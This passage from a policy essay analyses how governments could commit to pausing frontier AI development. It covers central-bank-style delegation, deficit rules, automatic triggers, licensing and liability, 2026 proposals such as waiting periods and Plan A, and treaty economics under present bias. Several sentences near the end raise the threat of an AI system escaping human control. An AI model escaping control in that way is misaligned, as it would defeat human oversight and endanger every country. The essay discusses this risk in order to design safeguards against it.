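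How well an arrangement binds a government also depends on how long it takes to change. If changing it takes longer than the gap between two thresholds, the government has to begin while it still wants the pause, as with a notice period.

### Handing the decision to an agency

The economist Kenneth Rogoff made the classic case for delegation in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). He argued that a government unable to keep its promise of low inflation should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the earlier inflation example, a government left to itself ends up with 4 per cent inflation and a loss of 8. A banker who gives inflation twice the weight would choose 2 per cent, people would expect 2 per cent, and the loss would fall to 2. A banker who cared only about inflation would choose zero, but would do nothing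 for employment when oil prices jumped, for example. Rogoff concluded that the best banker dislikes inflation more than the public does but still gives some weight to employment.

The same reasoning applies to a pause. Suppose an agency has the same β of 0.7 as the government but cares w times as much about later harm. If a pause costs 10 and avoids harm H, the agency pauses when 0.7 × w × H is greater than 10. When H is 13, a w of 1.1 is just enough for it to pause. If w is 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7), the extra concern cancels the bias, and the agency pauses whenever the harm exceeds the cost. If w is 2, it pauses for any harm above 7.1, even when the pause costs more than the harm it prevents.

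Most of the evidence on delegation comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation without worse growth or unemployment. The economist Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause, because countries with a strong lobby against inflation tend to have both low inflation and independent banks. A central bank can also be independent by law but not in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found no clear link between legal independence and inflation in developing countries, where inflation was instead higher if governments often replaced their central bank governors.

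A government that cannot give an agency orders can still choose who runs it. Long, overlapping terms slow the replacement of an agency's leaders, but only if the government respects them. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent US agencies before their terms ended, and the Supreme Court let some of the dismissals stand while the lawsuits continued.

Agencies also depend on money and on the industry they oversee. Computer Weekly reported that British regulators told a parliamentary committee that they were short of resources more than legal powers, and that much of their enforcement therefore came after the event. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has ample power to ground an aircraft, but in March 2019 it was among the last major regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. It had let Boeing's employees do much of the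 work of certifying the aircraft as safe.

Many bodies called independent can only advise. The British government, for example, can reject the emissions limit that the Climate Change Committee recommends, but it must publish its reasons. Suppose a government would be embarrassed to reject similar advice on an AI pause, and that this lowered its payoff by 0.5. It would then defer the pause only if the harm avoided by pausing was below 13.6, compared with 14.3 without the adviser. The adviser would prevent some harmful deferrals, but not the one in the example.

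If the body could order a pause itself, the government would have to overrule it openly to defer the pause. The Bank of England Act 1998 allows the Treasury to overrule the Bank on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury must put its order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. No government has yet used this power. A similar override for an AI pause would let elected politicians make the final decision but require them to defend a deferral in public.

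### Targets that the next majority can change

A legislature can write a pause into law, but a later majority can amend it, as the EU did when it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. The US Congress tried to bind itself by statute in 1985 with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a falling limit on the federal deficit, ending in a balanced budget in 1991. If forecasts showed the deficit well above the limit, automatic spending cuts would make up the difference.

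| Financial year | Limit set in 1985 ($ billion) | Limit set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |
| 1992 | – | 28 | 290 |
| 1993 | – | 0 | 255 |

In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger because Congress could remove the official who decided on the cuts. Congress repaired the trigger in 1987 and, in the same law, postponed the deadline for a balanced budget by two years. The new deficit limits required almost no reduction at first and large reductions later.

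The limits also applied to the forecast deficit rather than the actual one. Optimistic assumptions could keep a forecast within the limit, and Congress could shift payments from one year into another. If the deficit grew after the official forecast for the year, no further cuts followed. An AI law that relied on a developer's forecast of what its next model could do would have a similar weakness.

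By the autumn of 1990, the Act required cuts of more than $80 billion in one year. Congress and President Bush instead agreed to raise taxes and limit some kinds of spending, and in effect abandoned the deficit targets. The threat of automatic cuts had helped force that agreement, so the Act achieved something even though the government never met its targets. The economy had also entered a recession, and rescuing failed savings banks was adding to the deficit, so even a government without present bias might have revised the targets.

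Some countries put rules in their constitutions to make them harder to change. Germany's "debt brake", adopted in 2009, limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 per cent of annual output, and changing it required two-thirds majorities in both houses of parliament. Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats defended the rule in the election campaign of early 2025. On 4 March, nine days after the Christian Democrats won, they and the Social Democrats announced that they would loosen it. By 21 March both houses had approved the change, which exempted most defence spending and allowed a €500 billion fund for infrastructure.

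The parties held the vote in the outgoing parliament because opponents would have had enough seats in the new one to block the change. A two-thirds requirement therefore did not slow the change once the largest parties agreed. Merz could point to new information, since doubts about American military support for Europe had increased sharply that winter. But he had opposed a quick reform weeks earlier, so his critics called the change a broken promise.

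Britain has no constitutional lock of this type, because one Parliament cannot bind the next. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required a two-thirds vote in the House of Commons to call an early election. In 2019 Boris Johnson repeatedly failed to get that majority. His government then set the election date through a short law, which needed only a simple majority. Parliament could use the same method to get around a British law that required a two-thirds vote to suspend an AI pause.

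### When the pause happens unless someone stops it

An automatic trigger makes the pause the default. Once the trigger is met, the pause starts without a vote, and opponents have to organise a vote to stop it.

The closure of American military bases shows how well this can work. Most members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases, but each fought to keep the ones in their own district, and for about a decade before 1988 almost no major base closed. Congress then created a new procedure. Under the 1990 version, the Pentagon proposes a list of closures to an independent commission, which can change it. The president must accept or reject the commission's list as a whole. If he accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the entire list within 45 days. He can veto that resolution, so stopping the closures may take a two-thirds majority in both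 houses.

Congress held five rounds of military base closures between 1988 and 2005 and never blocked a list of proposed closures. In the last round, the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the list. Members whose districts had no closures had little reason to help the others, and nobody could trade one base for another.

But the default applied only after Congress chose to begin a round. The Pentagon has asked for another round several times since 2005, and Congress has refused. A trigger for an AI pause would have to start automatically at each threshold. Otherwise, a government could avoid the pause by never beginning the procedure.

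Reversing the default is not enough if a majority wants to override it every time. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, that automatically cut doctors' fees whenever spending grew too fast. A cut of about 5 per cent took effect in 2002. From 2003 Congress passed 17 laws to postpone or cancel further cuts, then repealed the formula in 2015. Many of the postponements left the accumulated shortfall in place, so the next scheduled cut was larger, and by the end it had reached 21 per cent. This is the repeated deferral that the beta-delta model describes, though many legislators had also come to think the formula was badly designed.

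Base closures hurt a minority of districts, while lower Medicare fees threatened doctors and older patients in every district. An AI pause would fall hardest on a handful of developers, but their customers and investors live everywhere, so the politics might look more like Medicare's. The members who voted for the base-closure procedure also didn't know which bases would be on the list, whereas legislators voting on a pause would already know which companies it would stop.

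### Money, licences and liability

A government can also penalize developers that pass a threshold without adequate safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed fines that would be based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). Such fines discourage developers from breaking a rule but do much less to stop a government from suspending it, because officials who want to defer a pause can decline to collect them.

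A licence that expires at each threshold puts more pressure on the government. If officials do nothing, the developer must stop training until a named official signs a renewal, and that official would have to answer for any accident. The government's temptation is still 0.9, but giving in now requires a deliberate act.

People who suffer harm can bring lawsuits without depending on officials. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Amodei also wants states to be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas. Both positions would increase the number of people who would have to agree before a developer could ignore a danger. A draft Senate bill would reduce that number. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington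 block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would override state AI laws, although it would also create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

Damages are paid late, however, so a present-biased developer discounts them. Compulsory insurance would bring the payment forward. In the example where a pause always costs 10 and each threshold of delay causes expected harm of 3, deferring seems to cost only 0.7 × (3 + 10) = 9.1. If the developer had to pay an insurer 3 in advance to cover the harm, deferring would seem to cost 3 + 0.7 × 10 = 10, the same as pausing now. This assumes the developer would otherwise bear all the harm itself, which is unlikely.

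Insurance also works only for accidents that an insurer could survive and pay for. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, but since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has limited their liability for an accident. No payout could compensate anyone for a permanent loss of control over AI.

### The proposals of 2026

None of the main proposals to stop or slow frontier AI is yet binding law in Britain or the United States. On 29 September the leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that no new laws had followed by early December. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest AI bills in American states failed, while those close to what companies already did became law.

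*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company. If it could block only release, a developer could keep using a dangerous model to build the next one. Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the country's data protection regulator can act only on how people deploy and use AI, and cannot refuse approval to a new product.

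A power to block a model still leaves officials to decide at the time whether to use it. They would have to find that the model posed an unacceptable risk, and a government with a β of 0.7 would use the power only against expected harm above 14.3, the same threshold as for any other pause. The power would still help a little, because a government that had it could not blame the lack of a law and would have to explain why it ignored a failed test.

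Amodei's proposed "speed limit" is closer to an automatic trigger. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training. The wait would apply without anyone having to show that the model was dangerous. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially, and the outline does not mention shortening it. But someone would have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, and a developer might avoid the rule by making many small improvements.

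The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the wait's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty. Lifland considers the wait a good first step but much too short.

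*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. Lifland expects it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Anthropic can end either measure at any time.

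The AI Futures Project, where Lifland worked, had set out its own options in August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with the simplest option and moving to more demanding ones as the government becomes able to enforce them. They would choose either minimum shares of computing power or the age limit on models, not both.

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Whose judgement it depends on |
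|---|---|---|
| Amodei: power to block | Stop a model's release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable | The government of the day |
| Amodei: waiting period | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for AI research | Whoever defines "significantly greater" |
| AI Futures Project: temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all computing power to serve customers | Whoever orders and ends the pause |
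| AI Futures Project: minimum shares | Use, for example, 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research | Auditors, and the government that sets the shares |
| AI Futures Project: age limit | Use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research | Almost nobody, since the rule depends on a date |
| AI Futures Project: risk ceiling | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below, for example, 1 per cent a month | Independent assessors |

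The age limit is the strongest of these as a commitment device. It doesn't depend on a finding of danger, so a government cannot avoid it by questioning a test. Gan notes that a regulator would only need to observe which model a developer uses for its capability research. The risk ceiling requires the most judgement. Lifland and colleagues think it would be the best system if governments could run it well, but they admit its subjectivity makes it more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

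They also propose a way to deter developers from relabeling ordinary research as safety research to meet a minimum share. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results produced with the computing power they counted as safety work. Auditors would not have to judge each project, and a company would gain little by using that computing power to develop valuable capabilities, since its competitors could read the results.

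In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a power to halt deployments, controls on training and internal use, and evidence of safety before release. Requiring that evidence could make waiting the default, because a developer that could not provide it would have to delay release. But the committee insists that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide what risk is acceptable. On those terms, the power to halt deployments would allow a future government to pause but would not require it to.

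Developers disagree about the default too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a model, so release goes ahead unless OpenAI stops it. Eight days after OpenAI published that plan, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also warned against giving regulators overly broad powers.

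Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass. A veto would make a pause law difficult to pass. But once such a law was in force, it would also be difficult to repeal, because repeal would need the approval of both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

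### Capture, China and the next majority

David Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on the cost of compliance. He argues that a large developer with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of tests and audits, but that the same requirements would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Congress could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these too, because anyone can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

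Sacks's objection applies less to the waiting period, because only a company with a significantly more capable model has to wait, which gives its rivals time to catch up. A general halt to training could instead freeze the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company was winning the race as it prepared to sell shares to the public. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. His doubt is a reason to keep developers from choosing the regulator, but not necessarily to reject rules that one of them has proposed.

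Losing ground to China could make a pause cost much more than 10. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Amodei hopes to protect the American lead with limits on chip exports, better security, and action against companies that train their models on American ones. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because the technology available to copy or steal would be less advanced.

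Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown, far more than the lead over China allows, so it would probably take an international agreement. Without one, a domestic law that imposed a pause of several years might be abandoned at the first sign that China was catching up. The law could instead end the pause if an independent body found that a foreign developer had caught up. The government shouldn't make that finding itself, because when the time came it would have a strong incentive to conclude that a rival was close behind.

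Binding a government also raises a democratic objection. If voters elect a party that promised faster AI development, a law passed by its opponents should not stop it from keeping that promise. Britain's Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act, and they would be entitled to do so if they won. Most of the devices above allow such reversals, because a determined majority can replace an agency's leaders or repeal a law. It is harder to deal with a government that still supports the policy but wants to be excused from it once.

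A waiting period could distinguish between the two if the law allowed repeal but no exemptions. Suppose it divides the pause in the example into five equal waits, each costing 2 and avoiding harm of 2.6. When one is due, a government with β = 0.7 values it at 0.7 × 2.6 − 2 = −0.18 and would like to skip it. But it values each of the four later waits at 0.7 × 0.6 = +0.42, or +1.68 together. If it expects its successors to skip their waits without the law, it will accept this one to keep the rest. A government that no longer believed in the policy would repeal the law, as it should be able to. But a naive government might also repeal it, because it would trust its successors to wait without being forced.

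## Treaties among present-biased states with obligations that start later

A new majority can repeal a domestic law on its own, but it needs other countries' consent to change a treaty. Harstad and Kessler argue that this gives governments an extra reason to sign treaties, which can bind their successors as well as influence other countries. Present bias at home, which usually makes policy worse, can therefore make international agreements larger.

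Harstad and Kessler's argument depends on when a treaty's obligations begin. Suppose a pause costs a country 10 and avoids later harm of 13, and its government acts as if β were 0.7, perhaps because it may lose office. The government values a treaty that starts the pause immediately at −0.9, and one that starts it at the next threshold at +2.1. It would sign only the second treaty, because a successor would bear the cost. Harstad and Kessler therefore expect a treaty with immediate effect to attract fewer members.

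If the bias comes from turnover in office, the pause has to start after the next election, because an earlier date would leave the signing government with the whole burden. Timing matters less if the duty recurs. In the earlier example with five short waits, the government accepted the first, which it valued at −0.18, to secure four later ones worth +1.68.

The extra reason to sign a treaty disappears if a government can already bind its successors at home. American deficit limits and Britain's fixed-term parliaments suggest binding them is often difficult.

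### How many countries would join

Economists have long been puzzled that so many countries sign environmental treaties, because their standard model predicts that at most three will. The model assumes a "deep" treaty, in which each member takes full account of the harm it does to the others, so every new member increases everyone's obligations.

The model in Harstad's survey shows why so few countries join. Suppose each unit of effort by any country is worth 1 to every country, and making x units costs a country x²/2. A country on its own makes one unit, while each member of an m-country treaty makes m. A country that joins as the third member raises its effort from 1 to 3, at an extra cost of 4. It gains 2 from its own extra effort and 2 from the other members' extra effort, so it breaks even. A fourth country would incur 7.5 in extra costs and gain only 6, so it stays out and benefits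 from the members' effort.

Harstad and Kessler add present bias and distinguish between harm at home and harm abroad. If γ (gamma) is the harm that a unit of pollution does at home and ε (epsilon) is the harm it does to each other country, the number of members m can be at most

m = 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/(ε/γ)²).

When β is 1, the fraction is zero and the limit is 3. The table rounds the other limits down to whole countries.

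| Harm to each other country, relative to harm at home (ε/γ) | β = 1 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |

With β at 0.7, a fourth country joins only if the harm to each of the other countries is less than about 41 per cent of the harm at home. If the harm is equal everywhere, a fourth country won't join, however strong the present bias.

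A present-biased government wants to bind its successors only up to a point. When β = 0.7, it wants them to make 1.43 times the effort they otherwise would. When ε/γ is 0.1, a deep treaty among nine countries requires 2.6 times as much effort, which is still acceptable. When harm is equal everywhere, a treaty among only four countries requires 5.7 times as much.

An AI system that escaped human control could harm every country about equally, wherever its developer was based. For that danger, no additional governments would join a deep treaty because they wanted to bind their successors. Many might join for that reason if most of the harm stayed in the developer's country, as it might when AI puts people out of work or gives a domestic company too much political power. A treaty that also covered these problems might attract governments that would not sign one about extinction alone.

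### Conventions with the same duties for everyone

Some treaties require the same of each member however many countries join. The Ramsar Convention, for example, requires every member to protect at least one wetland on its own territory. It came into force in 1975 with 23 members and now has 172, but existing members do not protect more wetlands each time a country joins.

A government without present bias would not join such a convention if it had to do more than it would choose to do anyway. A present-biased government would accept an increase of up to 2(1 − β)/β over its usual effort, which is 86 per cent when β is 0.7. It would prefer an increase of half that size, 43 per cent. Beyond that, the rising cost of effort reduces the net benefit, which reaches zero at 86 per cent.

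This limit does not depend on how much harm crosses borders, but the effort needed does. When ε/γ is 0.1 and β is 0.7, a convention among up to nine countries can require the effort that is best for them jointly. If harm is equal everywhere, even two countries would need to increase their effort by 186 per cent to reach that level, far more than either would accept in a convention.

The "Manchester Compact" that Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt could work as a convention, because a country would benefit from independent checks on its own developers even if few other countries required them. A pause is harder to arrange this way. If pausing alone avoided only 4 of the 13 units of harm, because developers elsewhere carried on, the government would value a later pause at 0.7 × (4 − 10) = −4.2. It would sign only if the duty to pause depended on other countries pausing too.

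When countries differ in present bias, those with the lowest β have the most to gain from a treaty. Harstad and Kessler think this helps explain why democracies sign more environmental treaties than autocracies, since democratic governments change more often. By the same reasoning, an American president has a stronger motive to bind successors than China's leaders, who do not face competitive elections.

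### Signing and then defecting

The limits on membership assume that countries keep their promises. Because no world government can enforce those promises, Harstad and Kessler also consider a treaty that members obey only because a breach might end everyone else's cooperation. Such a deep treaty can last only if β is greater than 1/δ − 1. That means β must exceed 0.11 if δ is 0.9, but only 0.015 with the δ of 0.985 used earlier for six-month thresholds.

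Compliance also depends on the number of members and the chance that a breach ends cooperation, so passing this test is not enough. Harstad and Kessler plot a case in which δ is 0.9, ε/γ is 0.1 and that chance is 50 per cent. Their formulas give these limits.

| β | Most countries that would join | Most countries that would comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | None |
| 0.9 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 |
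| 0.2 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 12 | None |

Moderate present bias helps compliance, because a government has more to lose from the treaty's collapse if it expects its successors to do too little without the treaty. But compliance suffers when the bias is strong, because the saving from a breach is immediate and the collapse comes later. With β at 0.2, eleven countries would sign the treaty, but at most seven could sustain it.

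A treaty is also harder to renegotiate than a domestic promise, because when a government breaks a promise at home, its successor can forgive the breach. A country that breaks a treaty needs the other members to cooperate with it again, and they can insist on terms that hurt it more than them.

But this protects a treaty only when some members want to keep to it. In the steady-cost example, where each threshold of delay causes harm of 3, two governments with β = 0.7 would both rather wait one more threshold than pause on time, because they put the loss from waiting at 0.7 × (10 + 3) = 9.1 and the loss from pausing at 10. They can therefore agree to move the date. Many governments backed the EU's duties for high-risk AI, and the EU still postponed them. A partner with β = 0.9 would put the loss from waiting at 11.7 and refuse. A delayed start is therefore safer if at least one government with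 a veto will want the pause when it falls due.

### Treaties that help win elections

*The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) describes a political reason to sign a treaty other than fear of losing office. It explains why many environmental agreements promise a lot but include little enforcement. In its theory, an incumbent negotiates with re-election in mind and prefers a treaty that the country will obey only if the incumbent stays in office.

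Suppose that in the pause example the incumbent has a β of 0.7 and the challenger a β of 0.5. On the day the pause is due, the incumbent would gain 0.9 by breaking the treaty and the challenger would gain 3.5. If a breach brings an immediate penalty of 2, the incumbent will comply and the challenger will not, so voters who want the pause have a reason to re-elect the incumbent. A penalty of 4 would make both comply and remove that reason.

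An incumbent who mainly wants to bind an opponent should therefore ask for the larger penalty, and one who mainly wants votes should prefer the smaller. Public support for a pause treaty is weak evidence of which motive is stronger, and the penalties a government is willing to accept are better evidence. Battaglini and Harstad also find that governments can rely too heavily on green technology, instead of sanctions, to make their promises believable.

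Signing a treaty may not bind a country that never ratifies it. Harstad points out in a survey that the legislators who must approve an agreement may be more reluctant than its negotiators. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and Canada ratified it but later withdrew.

### Two proposals for an international halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some leading models of August 2025 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, and would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take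 decades.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a slower form of development that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would together raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI had reached roughly the level of the best human experts.

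| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | Training limits apply once the treaty is in force; owners have 120 days to move large groups of chips | A pause in new training during negotiations, then a longer pause in the mid-2030s |
| Main checks | Inspections of chips, training runs and research | Shared control of new chips and mutual audits of data centres |
| Cost of leaving | A year's notice and the loss of large groups of AI chips | Destruction of data centres built near the rival country |

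The draft treaty does not include the delay that would attract a present-biased government. A government that signed it would soon have to stop the largest training runs and face the companies that lost money. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path, in which the two countries first exchange information, then negotiate and test limits, and adopt the full treaty only at the fourth stage. This path would be easier to begin, but finishing one stage would not oblige a government to start the next, so it could complete the easier stages and keep deferring the full treaty. A single treaty with a date for every stage would avoid this problem.

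Scher and colleagues do not want to wait, for much the same reasons that Barnett, a coauthor of the draft, gives in *The Closing Window*. One reason is that better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit. At the rate of progress they cite, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would, after a two-year delay, permit a model as capable as one that takes nine times as many operations today.

Plan A combines early and late obligations. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that countries would declare their computing power and pause new training while they negotiated the detailed rules, so the signing governments would bear some of the burden. Later governments would probably have to carry out the longer pause. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected an American president to face the decision in 2028 or 2029. That president would need to win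 another election to be in office in the mid-2030s.

A shared ceiling has the advantage that the pause happens by default unless both countries agree to raise it. But if both governments are present-biased, they may agree each time to raise it once more.

Countries could also start with domestic limits, as Lifland and colleagues suggested a month after *AI 2040* appeared. They think the US government could impose such limits with little preparation and should move to an international agreement as soon as possible. A treaty that required only what American law already required would add little immediate burden and would make the law harder for a later government to abandon.

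### Finding the chips

Both proposals rely on AI chips because large groups of them are expensive and hard to hide. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the banned level. Intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, but groups of fewer than 100 might be very difficult to find.

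The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that monitoring technology for data centres would take one or two years to prepare. This work could begin as soon as governments signed, even if the pause started later. Otherwise they might reach the starting date unable to verify compliance and have a good excuse to postpone, as the EU did when its technical standards were late.

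### What it would cost to leave

The draft treaty requires a year's notice of withdrawal, which covers two thresholds if they come six months apart. A present-biased government would therefore have to decide on withdrawal while it still wanted the pause. A departing country would also have to give up its large groups of chips or disable them under supervision.

It is less clear who would make the United States or China comply. They would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and both would have to agree to its main decisions, so as drafted either could block a special inspection of its own sites. The two governments could also amend the treaty by themselves, so if both were present-biased, they could postpone a duty for everyone. Each could use its own intelligence services to detect cheating by the other. The draft permits sabotage or military strikes against AI facilities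 as a last resort, even in countries that have left the treaty.

Plan A would deter withdrawal in a different way. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own centres before the other could seize them, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. Both would then fall back on smaller stocks of chips, set aside to preserve the earlier balance of power. The loss would be immediate, so present bias would not make it seem smaller, and it would grow with every data centre built.

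In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that exposed data centres might encourage a surprise attack, or lead a government to destroy them during a false alarm. He adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests. These are serious objections, because a penalty that makes leaving painful for one government can also give its rival a target.

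One of Plan A's creators puts the chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years at about 50 per cent. A constant yearly risk would then be about 7 per cent, and one agreement in four would survive for twenty years. *Introducing Plan A* cites the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years, and the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted decades but expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project sees the risk of collapse as a reason to use the time to develop safer AI instead of halting for as long as Scher and colleagues propose. A collapse could also leave the world worse off than before if countries had accumulated more chips in the meantime and then used them to race.

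### What Washington and Beijing have said

The Center for American Progress (2026) reported plans for US-China talks on AI to follow Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in May 2026, with US treasury secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Another report denied that AI would be discussed. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) had described the two countries as moving further apart.

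Bessent objects to the United States pausing alone, and a treaty that verifiably bound China would address that objection. If China offered such a treaty and the United States still refused, fear of China would no longer be enough to explain the refusal. Present bias might explain it, particularly if the United States then accepted the same treaty with a later start.

The AI Futures Project thinks China could accept an agreement because it shares some American worries and would benefit from a verified tie while it is behind in AI. That motive would weaken if China caught up. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a general description of this problem, in which a rising power "cannot bind its future self" and its rival cannot trust its promises. Better AI might eventually help governments enforce an agreement, but the agreement would also have to hold in its first years, when enforcement would be weakest.

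### Few leaders, military rivals and a single disaster

Harstad and Kessler's model fits AI less well than it fits wetlands or pollution. The limit of three members may not matter much when two countries lead the field, since even governments without present bias would form a treaty of that size. But two countries may not be enough for long, because Scher and colleagues estimate that, without wider enforcement, another country would probably catch up with the frontier in a couple of years. They expect the United States and China to bring in other countries by offering access to AI facilities or threatening sanctions, neither of which is in the model.

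The model also assumes that a country's cost of effort does not depend on what other countries do. Between military rivals it does, because a country that pauses alone may fall behind. Suppose this risk accounts for 2 of a pause's total cost of 10. If a treaty makes the rival pause too, the cost falls to 8. A government with β = 0.7 values the avoided harm at 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, so it would now rather pause at once than never. But it would still prefer to start one threshold later, because it values that at 0.7 × (13 − 8) = +3.5 and starting at once at only 9.1 − 8 = +1.1. A treaty between rivals can therefore make a pause more attractive, but it still has to stop them from agreeing to postpone it.

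The threat that keeps the model's members compliant would also fail if a single violation caused a catastrophe. If a country emits too much one year, the others can respond the next, and the extra damage is usually small. If a developer secretly trains an AI that escapes human control, it may be too late to respond, and ending the treaty would only restart the race. Inspectors would have to find the training run before it finished, whereas under a climate treaty they can count emissions afterwards.
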